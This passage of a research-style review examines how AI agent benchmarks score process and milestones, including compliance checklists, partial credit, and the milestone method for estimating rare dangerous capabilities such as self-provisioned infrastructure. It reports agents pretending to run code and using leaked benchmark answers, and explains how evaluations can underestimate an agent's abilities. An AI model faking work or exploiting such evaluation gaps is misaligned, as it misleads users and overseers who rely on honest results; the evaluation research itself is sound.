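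In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that a correct answer isn't enough in fields such as medicine, finance and law. They observed agents that read only the abstract of a paper, pretended to run code, or found the right answer on the wrong website. Checking only the answer would miss all of these. The same habits may produce a wrong answer next time, and checking the process can reveal them first.

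*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) raises the same concern and recommends looking at observable actions, tool outputs and sources instead of an agent's reported reasoning, which nobody can verify.

Gritta and colleagues propose a compliance checklist for each task. A judge model reads the entire run and answers every question on the list yes or no. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and important questions can have more weight.

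In one of their tasks, the agent has to find a particular Formula 1 race and add up the points scored there by all drivers over 28. The checklist has 12 questions, including whether the agent looked up the season's calendar, named the right five drivers and used a code tool for the addition. The three agents did as follows:

| Agent | Weighted compliance | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | correct |
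| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | wrong |
| o3-mini | 25 | wrong |

GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for adding five numbers without a tool. GPT-4.1-mini apparently lost only 3 for a reasoning error about the drivers that made its answer wrong. Gritta and colleagues chose weights that penalise missing tool use more than faulty reasoning. They say that such choices are up to experts in each field, but the example shows that a compliance score can be a poor measure of what a user cares about.

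It is also doubtful that the missing tool call was a fault. The question given to the agent doesn't mention a code tool, and Anthropic advises that a task description should make clear everything the grader checks. The calendar question has a similar weakness. A page about one race may well name the next, and an agent that found it there would not need to search for the full calendar.

A checklist can miss valid routes, so Gritta and colleagues recommend a closer look when an agent gets a correct answer with a low compliance score. The cause may be a shortcut, a mistake in the checklist or "a brand new trajectory". Some of o3-mini's answers in their tests may be such cases. On 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, it gave six correct answers with a weighted compliance of 44, while GPT-4.1-mini gave five with a compliance of 70. Some agents found leaked GAIA answers online,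 so shortcuts are a plausible explanation, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether an agent took a shortcut or found a valid new route.

The study is small, with only five tasks besides the 15 from GAIA, but it shows that a judge model can apply these checklists. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with people's on about 96% of the GAIA questions and 98% of the others. It is not yet known whether agents with higher compliance cause less harm. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) adds that a signal can help predict an agent's next action without showing which step caused a failure. An unticked checklist item is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may have nothing to do with why the agent failed.

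#### Requirements and habits

Asking whether a step matters in its own right resolves much of the disagreement. A support agent should verify a customer's identity before a refund, even if the customer turns out to be genuine, so it is fair to fail an agent that skips this check. Looking up a profile before changing a booking is just one way to do the task, and an agent shouldn't fail for skipping it.

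Microsoft accepts this in principle, since it says that tool calls matter when a task requires or prohibits a particular action. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes judging the quality of a process from verifying that a run met its requirements. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends reporting measures of outcome and process together. It seems best to keep them as separate numbers, because an average would hide the runs where they disagree, which are the ones most worth reading.

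### How well do the repairs work?

The most direct way to accept more routes is to write a list of milestones for each one and give the agent its highest score on any list. The liquid task could have one list for the stove and another for the furnace. A task with three stages and two options at each would have eight complete routes, but the author could cover them with six conditions, joined in pairs by "or". An agent that heats the liquid some other way would still lose credit. If the benchmark checks success separately, authors can find such routes by reading runs that succeeded without meeting every milestone.

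Another repair is to keep only milestones that every solution needs. The original juice task had a good candidate, cooling the juice by at least 5 °C, which doesn't depend on how the agent cools it. The full list might require that the agent is with the juice, that the juice has cooled by 5 °C and that it is solid. The agent that froze the juice without a thermometer would then score 1 instead of 0.8. The agent that opened the appliances and left the juice warm would score 1/3 for being with the juice, provided the juice was in the kitchen. The program would need access to the simulator's temperatures, because a text pattern can match only what the agent sees.

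This makes the score fairer but less detailed. The more the solutions to a task differ, the fewer milestones they share. If they share only the finished result, the progress rate is the same as the success rate.

Neither repair detects damage. ToolSandbox's forbidden events can, but only damage that someone anticipated. Comparing the entire final database with the expected one can also catch changes that nobody foresaw. For the quiet-room task, ThinkingBox makes this comparison using a hash, a short value computed from the data. If any record differs, the hash changes.

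Such a comparison is strict. After Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B further, the agent left the hotel booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts, but one attempt still didn't match the expected records because a tag was missing. The method also needs a controlled environment with a known starting state, so it doesn't suit live websites, and it can't detect an agent that reads private information without changing anything.

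The table shows the results of different checks on four imagined runs of the quiet-room task. In each run, the agent correctly updates the booking and the ticket.

| Check | Makes the four expected calls | Skips the profile | Also changes another guest's booking | Also opens another guest's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly four calls in the expected order | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Share of the expected calls, in any order | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
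| Correct booking and ticket | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Entire database as expected | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Correct booking and ticket, with other profiles forbidden | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The strict sequence rejects both harmful runs, but it would also reject a harmless repeated request. A benchmark for agents that handle personal data needs to both compare the database and forbid access to other profiles, because together these checks accept the first two runs and reject the last two.

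### Tasks without any milestones

All these repairs assume that someone knows what the finished task should look like. In the original Jericho games, players explore without a fixed goal, and a full game can take 50 to 300 steps. Ma and colleagues wrote a new goal for each of the 20 games, with no more than 15 subgoals. In Zork, the agent only has to find the entrance to a dungeon, which takes eight steps, while the original game also requires exploring the dungeon. We therefore learn little from the benchmark about how well an agent explores without a given goal.

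Ma and colleagues count 40 environments as adapted, but they include only those changed to get a single set of subgoals, so the count leaves out these 20 games. With the games added, at least 60 environments, or 5.9%, differ from the originals.

Research tasks are hard to divide into milestones for a different reason. Anthropic points out that experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, and the correct answer may change as new sources appear. Anthropic suggests checking whether sources support the claims, whether the sources are reliable, and whether the report covers certain key facts. The first two checks can be much the same for every report, but someone has to choose the key facts for each new question.

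In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, an account of a workshop held by the Brookings Institution and Carnegie Mellon University, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) conclude that many existing evaluation methods are poorly suited to agents with open-ended goals. The same problem arises in everyday use, even when the goal is clear. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a folder of family photos has no list of milestones and no copy of the correct final folder, so grading the end state is no easier than grading the steps.

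Gritta and colleagues argue that checking the process could help here, because activities such as planning, choosing tools and reading documents recur across tasks, even when the answer is unknown. That is plausible, but their study doesn't test it. The Formula 1 checklist names the correct races and drivers, so its author had to solve the task first.

Experts can read the runs instead, but only on a small scale. According to *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk, records of long runs are too large for experts to review consistently. The talk presents software that picks out the relevant evidence for them, but experts still have to decide on the success criteria and milestones before it can start.

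## Does a milestone score predict whether an agent can finish the task?

Most benchmarks report the share of milestones an agent reaches, and readers take a higher share to mean that the agent will finish more tasks. This share separates strong agents from weak ones but can mislead about agents of similar strength. Safety evaluators also measure how often an agent passes each milestone and multiply these rates to estimate the chance of a full success that is too rare to observe. These estimates are precise, but they are too low if the agent can finish without passing every listed milestone.

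### The share of milestones reached

Wang and colleagues report the share of subgoals and the share of tasks that each of 14 models completed on OSWorld-Pro, their benchmark of long computer tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna completed the most subgoals, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks. The table gives percentages for 11 of the models, counting only subgoals that the annotators considered feasible. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

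| Model | Subgoals completed | Tasks completed | Tasks predicted if failures were independent | Subgoals completed within failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.2 | 74.4 | 52 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1 | 74.8 | 52 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.8 | 70.8 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0 | 76.7 | 42 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.2 | 76.4 | 35 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 27 | 40 |
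| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 75.7 | 24 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 78.2 | 55.1 | 10 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.9 | 59.0 | 3 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.0 | 39.3 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.9 | 32.1 | 0.4 | 34 |

The share of subgoals a model completes is a good rough guide to how many tasks it finishes. All seven models that complete more than 85% of subgoals finish more than 70% of the tasks, and all five that complete less than 60% finish less than 40%. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.79 across all 14 models, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. But it is −0.64 among the top seven, where models that complete more subgoals tend to finish fewer tasks.

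Seven models are too few to conclude that models that complete more subgoals tend to finish fewer tasks. Opus 4.8 finished 237 of the 305 tasks and Luna finished 227, but each model ran each task only once, so a second run might reverse their order. Still, Luna's 6.5-point lead on subgoals clearly didn't come with a similar lead on finished tasks.

#### Why the shares can't simply be multiplied

Suppose that an agent's chance of completing any subgoal equals its overall share, and that failing one subgoal has no effect on the others. An OSWorld-Pro task has 9.2 subgoals on average, so the predicted success rates are

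- Luna: 0.932^9.2 ≈ 0.52
- Opus 4.8: 0.867^9.2 ≈ 0.27

Luna actually finished 74.4% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 finished 77.7%. The prediction was 22 points too low for Luna and 51 points too low for Opus 4.8, and it wrongly placed Luna ahead.

The calculation uses the average of 9.2 subgoals for every task, although the lists range from 2 to 27 and short ones are easier to complete. Adjusting for this spread raises the predictions to roughly 55% and 33%, but most of the gap remains. The calculation also treats all subgoals as equally hard and includes the few infeasible ones in the average.

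The main reason for the gap is that failures cluster. Imagine ten tasks with ten subgoals each. One agent misses a single subgoal in every task, and another completes nine tasks and does nothing in the tenth. Both complete 90% of the subgoals, but the first finishes no tasks and the second finishes nine. In general, if every task has *K* subgoals and an agent completes a share *q* of them, its success rate *S* can lie anywhere in the range

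1 − *K*(1 − *q*) ≤ *S* ≤ *q*

(or between 0 and *q* if the left side is negative). With *K* = 9.2, Luna's share is consistent with any success rate from 37% to 93%, and Opus 4.8's share is consistent with any rate from 0% to 87%.

Opus 4.8's missed subgoals were more clustered within tasks than Luna's. If failed tasks have as many subgoals as the others, Opus 4.8 completed about 40% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, while Luna completed about 73%. Luna's failures were mostly near misses, which earn a lot of partial credit.

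A simple chain reproduces the results for Opus 4.8. Suppose a task has nine subgoals, the agent completes each one it tries with probability *r*, and it gets no further after its first failure. Its success rate is then *r*⁹, and on average it completes a share of (*r* + *r*² + … + *r*⁹)/9 of the subgoals. Opus 4.8's success rate of 77.7% requires *r* = 0.972, which gives a share of 87%, close to the observed 86.7%. For Luna, the same calculation gives 85%, well below the observed 93.2%. Luna apparently often misses one subgoal and completes later ones.

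In many of the tasks, an agent can miss one subgoal and still complete others, even though Wang and colleagues chose tasks whose subgoals build on one another. In one task, the agent has to prepare a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation for a quarterly review. If it forgets the bar chart in the spreadsheet, it can still write the whole report.

The human-labelled runs also show clustering. In these runs, the agent tried and failed 9.5% of all subgoals, all of them feasible, and never attempted another 23.1%. An agent that fails early can therefore miss out on credit for much work it might have been able to do.

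Two features of the benchmark limit what these results show. OSWorld-Pro has no separate check of the finished product, so it would count an agent that finished by another route as having failed. Its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, may also favour the three GPT-5.6 models, which have the three highest subgoal shares.

### Results on other benchmarks

On other benchmarks, partial credit has changed the ranking much less. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, collected results from 30 agent benchmarks, three of which had several checks per task. They scored each run on these three both as all-or-nothing and by the share of checks it passed:

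| Benchmark | Agents | Full success (%) | Average share of checks passed (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 15.1 | 34.0 | 0.986 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 80.0 | 89.2 | 1.000 |
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 5 | 0.17 | 29.3 | 0.975 |

The result for TheAgentCompany is the most informative because it covers 18 agents, but they differ so widely in ability that almost any sensible score would rank the very strong ones above the very weak ones. Similarly, on OSWorld-Pro, milestone scores and task success agree closely across the whole range of agents but disagree near the top. On HarveyAI-Lab, the size of the data set suggests that only about six runs succeeded in full, so the ranking by success is itself unreliable. Krsteski and colleagues also warn that the correlations describe the runs they observed and may not hold for other agents.

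Near misses, meaning runs that failed after passing at least 80% of the checks, made up 8.2% of the runs on HarveyAI-Lab, 1.1% on TheAgentCompany and none on τ²-bench. The last two figures are low largely because TheAgentCompany has about three checks per task and τ²-bench fewer than two. A run that misses one check out of three or four is already below 80%.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, reports that failed runs pass between 52% and 66% of their test cases on average, depending on the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 65% of the test cases in tasks it failed, while the weaker Kimi K2.6 passed about 52%. The paper nevertheless suggests that strong agents either solve a whole task or "miss cleanly", because the gap between their partial score and their success rate is small. That gap can be small because a strong agent fails fewer tasks. If an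 agent fails 20% of tasks and passes 65% of the test cases in those, the gap is 0.2 × 65 = 13 points. An agent that fails 60% and passes 52% would have a gap of 31 points.

### Telling strong agents apart

A milestone score can't exceed 1, so it leaves little room to distinguish agents once they finish most tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used existing runs on eight benchmarks to test how well different scores separate leading agents. Five of the benchmarks release a continuous result for each run, such as a contest score or how many times faster the agent made a program.

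Unlike a milestone, a speedup measures the quality of the result and can exceed that of the reference solution. For a quantity *J*, with a baseline *J*_base and a reference *J*_ref, the graded score is

*s* = log(*J*/*J*_base) / log(*J*_ref/*J*_base)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Invalid results score 0. Suppose that a human expert made a program four times faster and that the baseline is no speedup. An agent that makes it twice as fast scores log 2/log 4 = 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times faster scores 2. On a pass-or-fail test with the expert as the bar, the scores would be 0, 1 and 1. If partial credit stopped at the reference, they would be 0.5, 1 and 1.

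Dong and colleagues then divided the top ten models on each benchmark into tiers, which are groups of models that a statistical test can't separate. More tiers mean a finer ranking.

| Benchmark | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit above the reference too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software, seven models) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
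| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR's tasks (mainly software and research) | 3 | 3 | not available |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The middle column is the closest to a milestone score, and it shows a small benefit on only one benchmark, SWE-fficiency. Nearly two thirds of the runs there fell short of the expert, and partial credit separated the models slightly better. On MLE-bench, partial credit made the ranking coarser. On ALE-Bench, it made almost no difference because five models beat the median human on 39 of the 40 problems. Giving credit for beating that human by a wide margin restored the three tiers.

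This is indirect evidence about milestones, because partial credit for a mediocre result isn't the same as credit for completing half of the steps. But it suggests that adding milestones won't help rank agents that already reach nearly all of them. A measure of quality can help distinguish them, if the task has one. In a new test by Dong and colleagues on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, all runs by three models passed a task on speeding up a portfolio calculation, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two.

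Most agent tasks have no such quantity. Dong and colleagues found one in the tests of 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, but in none of the 80 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. For example, an agent asked to put a meeting in a calendar either does so or doesn't.

### Estimating successes too rare to observe

For dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, even a small chance of success matters. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that 100 complete runs contain no success at all. Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, therefore introduced what they call the milestone method:

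1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order.
2. Prepare a starting state for each milestone in which all the earlier ones are already complete.
3. Run the agent several times from each starting state and record how often it passes the next milestone.
4. Multiply the rates.

In symbols, for milestones *M*₁ to *M*ₙ,

P(task) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₙ | *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ₋₁)

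where P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone once the agent has passed the first. This avoids the mistake in the OSWorld-Pro calculation, which multiplied the overall shares. In the chain that fits Opus 4.8, the overall share is 87%, but the chance of completing a subgoal after all the earlier ones is 97%. Only the second number gives the right success rate when multiplied.

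Phuong and colleagues ran two Gemini models on the task "Implement paper", ten times from each of four starting states. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models failed every unguided run, and that Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task in one attempt below 1 in 2,700.

That is a strong conclusion from 40 failures, and it depends on the assumption that the agent has to pass all four milestones. The method starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each milestone. After ten failures, the average estimate for a milestone is 1/12, and the product of four such estimates is 1/20,736. The published bound is higher because it is the upper end of a 97.5% interval. The same calculation for 40 failed runs of the complete task would give a bound of only about 1 in 12, and getting below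 1 in 2,700 would take nearly 10,000 failed runs.

#### Lower variance

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, show that the milestone estimate varies less from one experiment to the next than an estimate from complete runs. Let *p* be the true success rate, *p*ᵢ the rate for milestone *i*, and *N* the number of runs. The variances are

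- complete runs: *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*
- milestones, with *N* runs for each: *p*² × [∏ᵢ (1 + (1 − *p*ᵢ)/(*N p*ᵢ)) − 1]

The second is never larger than the first, provided the milestones really are necessary and the tests are independent. (The proof in the paper uses a slightly simpler formula that leaves out some small terms, but the result also holds with them.)

If a task has three milestones, each with a 10% success rate, the probability *p* of completing the whole task is 0.1%. Estimating *p* from 100 complete runs gives a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, about three times *p*. Estimating it from 100 runs per milestone gives a standard error of 0.05 points. Both methods take a similar amount of computation because each milestone run covers only part of the task.

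#### Routes that skip a milestone

Low variance doesn't help if the estimate settles on the wrong number. Suppose that an agent has to report a figure from a locked file. The evaluator sets two milestones, finding the password and then reading the figure in the file. But there is also an unlocked backup copy, which the evaluator has overlooked. Out of 100 complete runs:

- In 50, the agent looks for the password. It finds it in 20 of them and goes on to report the right figure in 10.
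- In the other 50, it looks for a backup and reports the right figure in 30.

The true success rate is 40%. Using the milestone method, the evaluator records that 20 of 100 runs find the password and that half of the runs with the password succeed, which gives an estimate of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. More runs would only make the evaluator more confident in the 10%. In a safety test, underestimating an agent's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

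Højmark and colleagues found errors of this kind in practice. They used ten short tasks involving programming, logic and arithmetic, most adapted from or similar to research questions in the GAIA benchmark. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which should suit the method. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o attempted each complete task and each milestone 100 times. For later milestones, the starting states came from the agent's own successful runs.

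The table shows six of the tasks, with all numbers in per cent. The second column counts any run with the right final answer. The third also requires the right answer at every milestone, in order.

| Task | Right final answer | All milestones right too | Milestone estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91 | 58 | 55.6 | 64.9 |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79 | 46 | 39.2 | 47.7 |
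| Analyse food sales | 95 | 73 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
| Identify who gave no gift | 48 | 38 | 31.7 | 39.8 |
| Modify and run a script | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96 | 96 | 95.2 | 96.6 |

The estimates agree well with the stricter count. For nine of the ten tasks, the strict success rate was inside the method's interval. But for seven tasks, the share of runs with the right final answer was above the interval's upper bound. Two were above it by less than two points, which could be chance, since the "true" rates also come from only 100 runs. For the freon and folder tasks, the gap is far too large to be chance.

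Averaged over all ten tasks, the agents gave the right final answer in 58% of runs, while the milestone estimate was 44%. Runs that missed a milestone but still ended correctly account for 12 of the 14 percentage points of difference. Højmark and colleagues expect larger errors on realistic tasks, where, for example, someone debugging a large program can often fix the faults in any order.

The script task shows another weakness in the estimate, which depends on who prepares the starting states as well as on the agent. The estimate was 0.1%, although 1% of complete runs passed every milestone. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, and those seven left poor programs for the next stage to build on. When the team replaced these programs with a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, which was too high.

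### How much evidence a record of failures provides

A bound for one attempt is of little help in judging an agent that can try thousands of times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study what an evaluator can conclude about many attempts from a "clean sheet", a record in which every milestone test failed. They prove that this depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

In the paper's example, the agent fails ten separate attempts at each of the four milestones. The aim is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The 40 failures can't rule out a success rate of 8.8% per milestone at that confidence level, because an agent with that rate would fail all 40 attempts about 2.5% of the time (0.912^40 ≈ 0.025).

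If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of this is 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006, and a streak could start at *B* − 3 places in a series of *B* attempts. The chance of at least one streak is therefore at most (*B* − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted proof raises this limit to 185.

If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, the four successes don't have to be consecutive, and the same record covers only 10 attempts. An agent that loses its progress whenever a session ends needs the four successes in a row, while one that keeps its accounts, files and money comes closer to keeping every milestone.

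The difference grows with the number of attempts. For a small permitted risk *ε*, an error probability *α* and *k* milestones, the smallest number of failed tests that suffices is approximately

- if the agent starts again after each failure: log(1/*α*) × (*B*/*ε*)^(1/*k*)
- if it keeps its progress: log(1/*α*) × *B*/(*k*! *ε*)^(1/*k*)

With four milestones, an evaluator who wants to limit the risk over a million attempts to 1 in 10,000 would need about 1,200 failed tests if the agent starts again on each attempt, and 16 million if it keeps its progress. Ten times as many attempts would require less than twice as many tests in the first case, but ten times as many in the second. If the agent keeps its progress at only some of the milestones, the number of tests needed is in between. The most efficient plan then divides nearly all the tests equally among the milestones in those stretches between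 save points that the agent is still unlikely to complete.

These proofs don't remove the bias that Højmark and colleagues found, because they assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route. They also assume that, whatever has happened before, its chance of passing a milestone never rises above the rate in the tests. This assumption fails if the agent learns from its failures or if its successes share a hidden cause. Suppose a task has two milestones, and an agent passes both in the 10% of campaigns where it understands a certain security system, but neither in the rest. Separate tests would show a 10% success rate for each milestone, and multiplying these rates would give 1%, although the agent completes 10% of its campaigns.

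## Can a language model write the milestones?

Ma and colleagues considered having language models write AgentBoard's subgoals, but concluded in 2024 that models "cannot accurately generate subgoals". They list this among the benchmark's limitations and report no experiment on it. They also point out that models did badly on the tasks themselves, but this doesn't show that models can't write subgoals, because listing the steps of a job is often easier than carrying them out.

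By 2026, several projects were using models to draft milestones. For OSWorld-Pro, a model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. For short tasks with a known set of tools, a model can now find about four fifths of the operations that experts list. The published tests don't yet show that scoring agents with generated milestones is as accurate as scoring them with hand-written ones.

### Six drafts and a vote

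DynSTEER, a system by Shi and colleagues, relies on several drafts of the milestones instead of one because no person checks them. Qwen3-Max writes the drafts without seeing a reference solution or the tests that determine whether the agent succeeded.

The system tries to generate six drafts per task, each a complete milestone graph with its own list of forbidden events. The model is prompted to include a milestone only if every valid solution must reach it, and to look for real alternatives from one draft to the next.

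A program then checks each draft, without using a language model, and discards it if it fails any of these conditions:

- every milestone that calls a tool, and every forbidden event, names a tool that exists and gives it suitable arguments;
- the arrows between milestones don't form a circle;
- if a milestone uses the output of another, the other one comes earlier and returns the right type of value.

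These checks catch invented tools and impossible orders, but they can't catch milestones that are possible yet unnecessary. The vote is meant to remove those. If *n* drafts are valid, a milestone stays in the final graph only if it appears in at least ⌈(*n* + 1)/2⌉ of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, with six valid drafts, a milestone must appear in at least four.

Suppose the task is to text Anna while the phone's cellular service is off, and all six drafts are valid:

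| Possible milestone | Drafts that include it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the message to Anna | 6 | kept |
| Turn on cellular service | 5 | kept |
| Look up Anna's number in the contacts | 4 | kept |
| Turn off low-battery mode | 3 | dropped |
| Find Anna's number in old messages | 2 | dropped |

The low-battery milestone has three of the six votes, which isn't a majority. If the program had discarded one of the drafts without it, the milestone would have had three votes out of five and stayed. The system votes on the arrows in the same way and then removes redundant ones. For instance, if A must come before B and B before C, it doesn't need an arrow from A to C.

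The vote works well when the drafts disagree about how to do something. If three drafts had looked up the number in the contacts and three in old messages, the system would have dropped both milestones, and an agent could have found the number either way. With four against two, the more popular route becomes compulsory. An agent that finds the number in old messages and texts Anna then matches only one of the three milestones, because the system doesn't credit the message until the agent has looked in the contacts. A vote measures how often the model thinks of a step, which isn't the same as whether the step is necessary. (People make this mistake too. ToolSandbox's hand-written graph for a very similar task also requires the contact search.)

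All six drafts also come from the same model, Qwen3-Max, so a mistake about how a tool works may appear in every draft, and voting would not remove it. Shi and colleagues don't compare the vote with a single draft, so it isn't clear how much the other five help.

#### Cutting a run into stages

DynSTEER uses the finished graph to divide a run into stages, so that a judge can assess the work toward one milestone at a time. Each stage ends when the agent reaches a milestone, and begins at the last earlier milestone that every path to that one in the graph passes through (its immediate dominator).

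Suppose the agent turns on the service with its second action, finds the contact with its fifth and sends the message with its seventh. In the graph, one path to the message goes through the service and another through the contact, so neither of these milestones is on both paths. The stage for the message therefore starts at the beginning of the run and includes both earlier milestones. If another milestone were telling the user that the message was sent, its stage would start at the seventh action.

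Fixed rules first score each stage on up to seven qualities, including progress, safety, efficiency and recovery from errors. Qwen3-Max takes over as a judge where those scores are low or uncertain. Qualities on which the agent did badly count for more in the next stage.

The system stops a run early when the agent triggers a forbidden event, when a stage scores below 0.4, or when the agent makes no progress towards the next milestones for 16 observations. The experiments used completed runs, so stopping one meant leaving the rest of its record out of the evaluation.

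### Comparison with expert graphs

Shi and colleagues tested generated milestones on 509 scenarios from ToolSandbox, which already has hand-written ones to compare them with. Precision in the table is the share of generated items that the experts also listed, and recall is the share of the experts' items that the system found. F1 combines the two.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool operations | 84.0% | 81.9% | 82.9% |
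| Forbidden events | 91.8% | 75.3% | 82.7% |

For every ten tool operations in the expert graphs, the system finds about eight and adds one or two of its own. An agent loses no credit for skipping an operation the system missed, but it does lose credit if it sensibly skips one the system added, possibly for later milestones as well.

The system missed about a quarter of the 704 forbidden events in the scenarios, which would be around 170. This is the most worrying result in the comparison, because an agent can do something harmful in those cases without affecting its score. Anyone using generated milestones for a safety test would still have to write, or at least complete, the list of forbidden events by hand.

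The generated graphs had a similarity of 0.789 to the expert graphs, where 1 means identical. The score depends on how many milestones and arrows one would have to add, remove or change to turn one graph into the other. Shi and colleagues don't explain how they convert the number of changes into a score, so it is hard to tell how many mistakes 0.789 represents. None of the generated graphs contained a cycle.

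These are good results for a method that needs no human work per task, but they come from favourable conditions. ToolSandbox's tasks are short, and a milestone usually corresponds to one tool call. The F1 score measures whether the right tools appear in the graph, and the study gives no separate figure for whether their arguments are right. ToolSandbox has also been public since 2024, so its milestones may have been in Qwen3-Max's training data. The study's other benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, has much longer programming tasks but no expert graphs, so the quality of the milestones there is unknown.

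### Does wider separation mean better scores?

The main claim for DynSTEER is that it improves "discriminability", the ability to tell agents apart, by over 85%. The comparison is with scoring each run as a whole, which on ToolSandbox means the benchmark's own score from hand-written milestones. The separation score is

*D* = (*σ*/*μ*) × √(share of pairs more than 1 point apart)

Here *μ* is the average of the agents' scores and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Four agents form six pairs. Their scores on ToolSandbox were:

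| Agent | Whole run | DynSTEER | Runs stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.80 | 73.38 | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.18 | 71.11 | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.68 | 65.03 | 27.2% |
| Qwen-Plus | 73.62 | 66.15 | 18.5% |
| *Separation* | 0.027 | 0.050 | |

The separation rose from 0.027 to 0.050 mainly because the standard deviation grew from 2.24 to 3.45. The average also fell from 75.8 to 68.9, which raised the separation because the standard deviation is divided by the average. The effect of the lower average has nothing to do with telling agents apart. Subtracting ten points from every whole-run score would raise the separation from 0.027 to 0.031 without changing the differences between agents.

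Finally, the two Qwen models are now 1.12 points apart, just over the 1-point threshold, so all six pairs count as distinct instead of five. But each model's score varied by almost a point between the three repetitions of the experiment, so chance could easily produce this difference.

#### The effect of early stopping

Much of the improvement depends on stopping runs early. Shi and colleagues switched off parts of the system on a subset of 100 scenarios:

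| Version | Separation |
|---|---|
| Whole-run scoring | 0.0228 |
| DynSTEER without early stopping | 0.0286 |
| DynSTEER with fixed weights and rule-based scoring only | 0.0311 |
| DynSTEER | 0.0528 |

Without early stopping, about four fifths of the gain over whole-run scoring disappears. The adaptive weights and judges matter almost as much, and they and early stopping seem to reinforce each other. There is no version with all of these switched off, so we can't tell how much the generated milestones and the division into stages contribute by themselves, though it is probably not much.

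One of the study's own examples suggests that early stopping may not separate agents fairly, because it can end runs that would have succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to set a reminder. It called a wrong tool with malformed arguments and made several more attempts before finding the right tool. The whole-run score was 1 because the agent had met all the requirements, but DynSTEER gave one stage 0.272, which is low enough to stop the run.

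Shi and colleagues present this as an advantage because the score now reflects how clumsily the agent worked. That is reasonable if one wants to measure clumsiness. But the agent did set the reminder, so the run was recoverable. The study doesn't report how many of the stopped runs ended in success, though the complete records would have shown this.

On ToolSandbox, forbidden events caused 57.6% of the early stops. The system wrote its own list of these events, and about 8% of them aren't on the experts' list, so some agents may have lost points for actions that the experts allow.

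#### Separation and accuracy

The adaptive weights spread scores out by design. In an example from the study, one agent scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two qualities and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the averages are 0.6 and 0.7, a gap of 0.1. If all the weight moves to each agent's weakest quality, the scores are 0.3 and 0.5, and the gap doubles to 0.2 even though the agents' work hasn't changed. Whether the larger gap is more accurate depends on whether an agent's worst quality matters more than its average, which can't be determined from the scores.

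A score can separate agents widely and still rank them wrongly. Showing that DynSTEER is more accurate would require comparing it with an independent measure, such as people's ratings of the same runs. The study compares it only with whole-run scoring, and the two partly agree. On ToolSandbox, they put five of the six pairs of agents in the same order and disagree only on the order of the two Qwen models, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.67.

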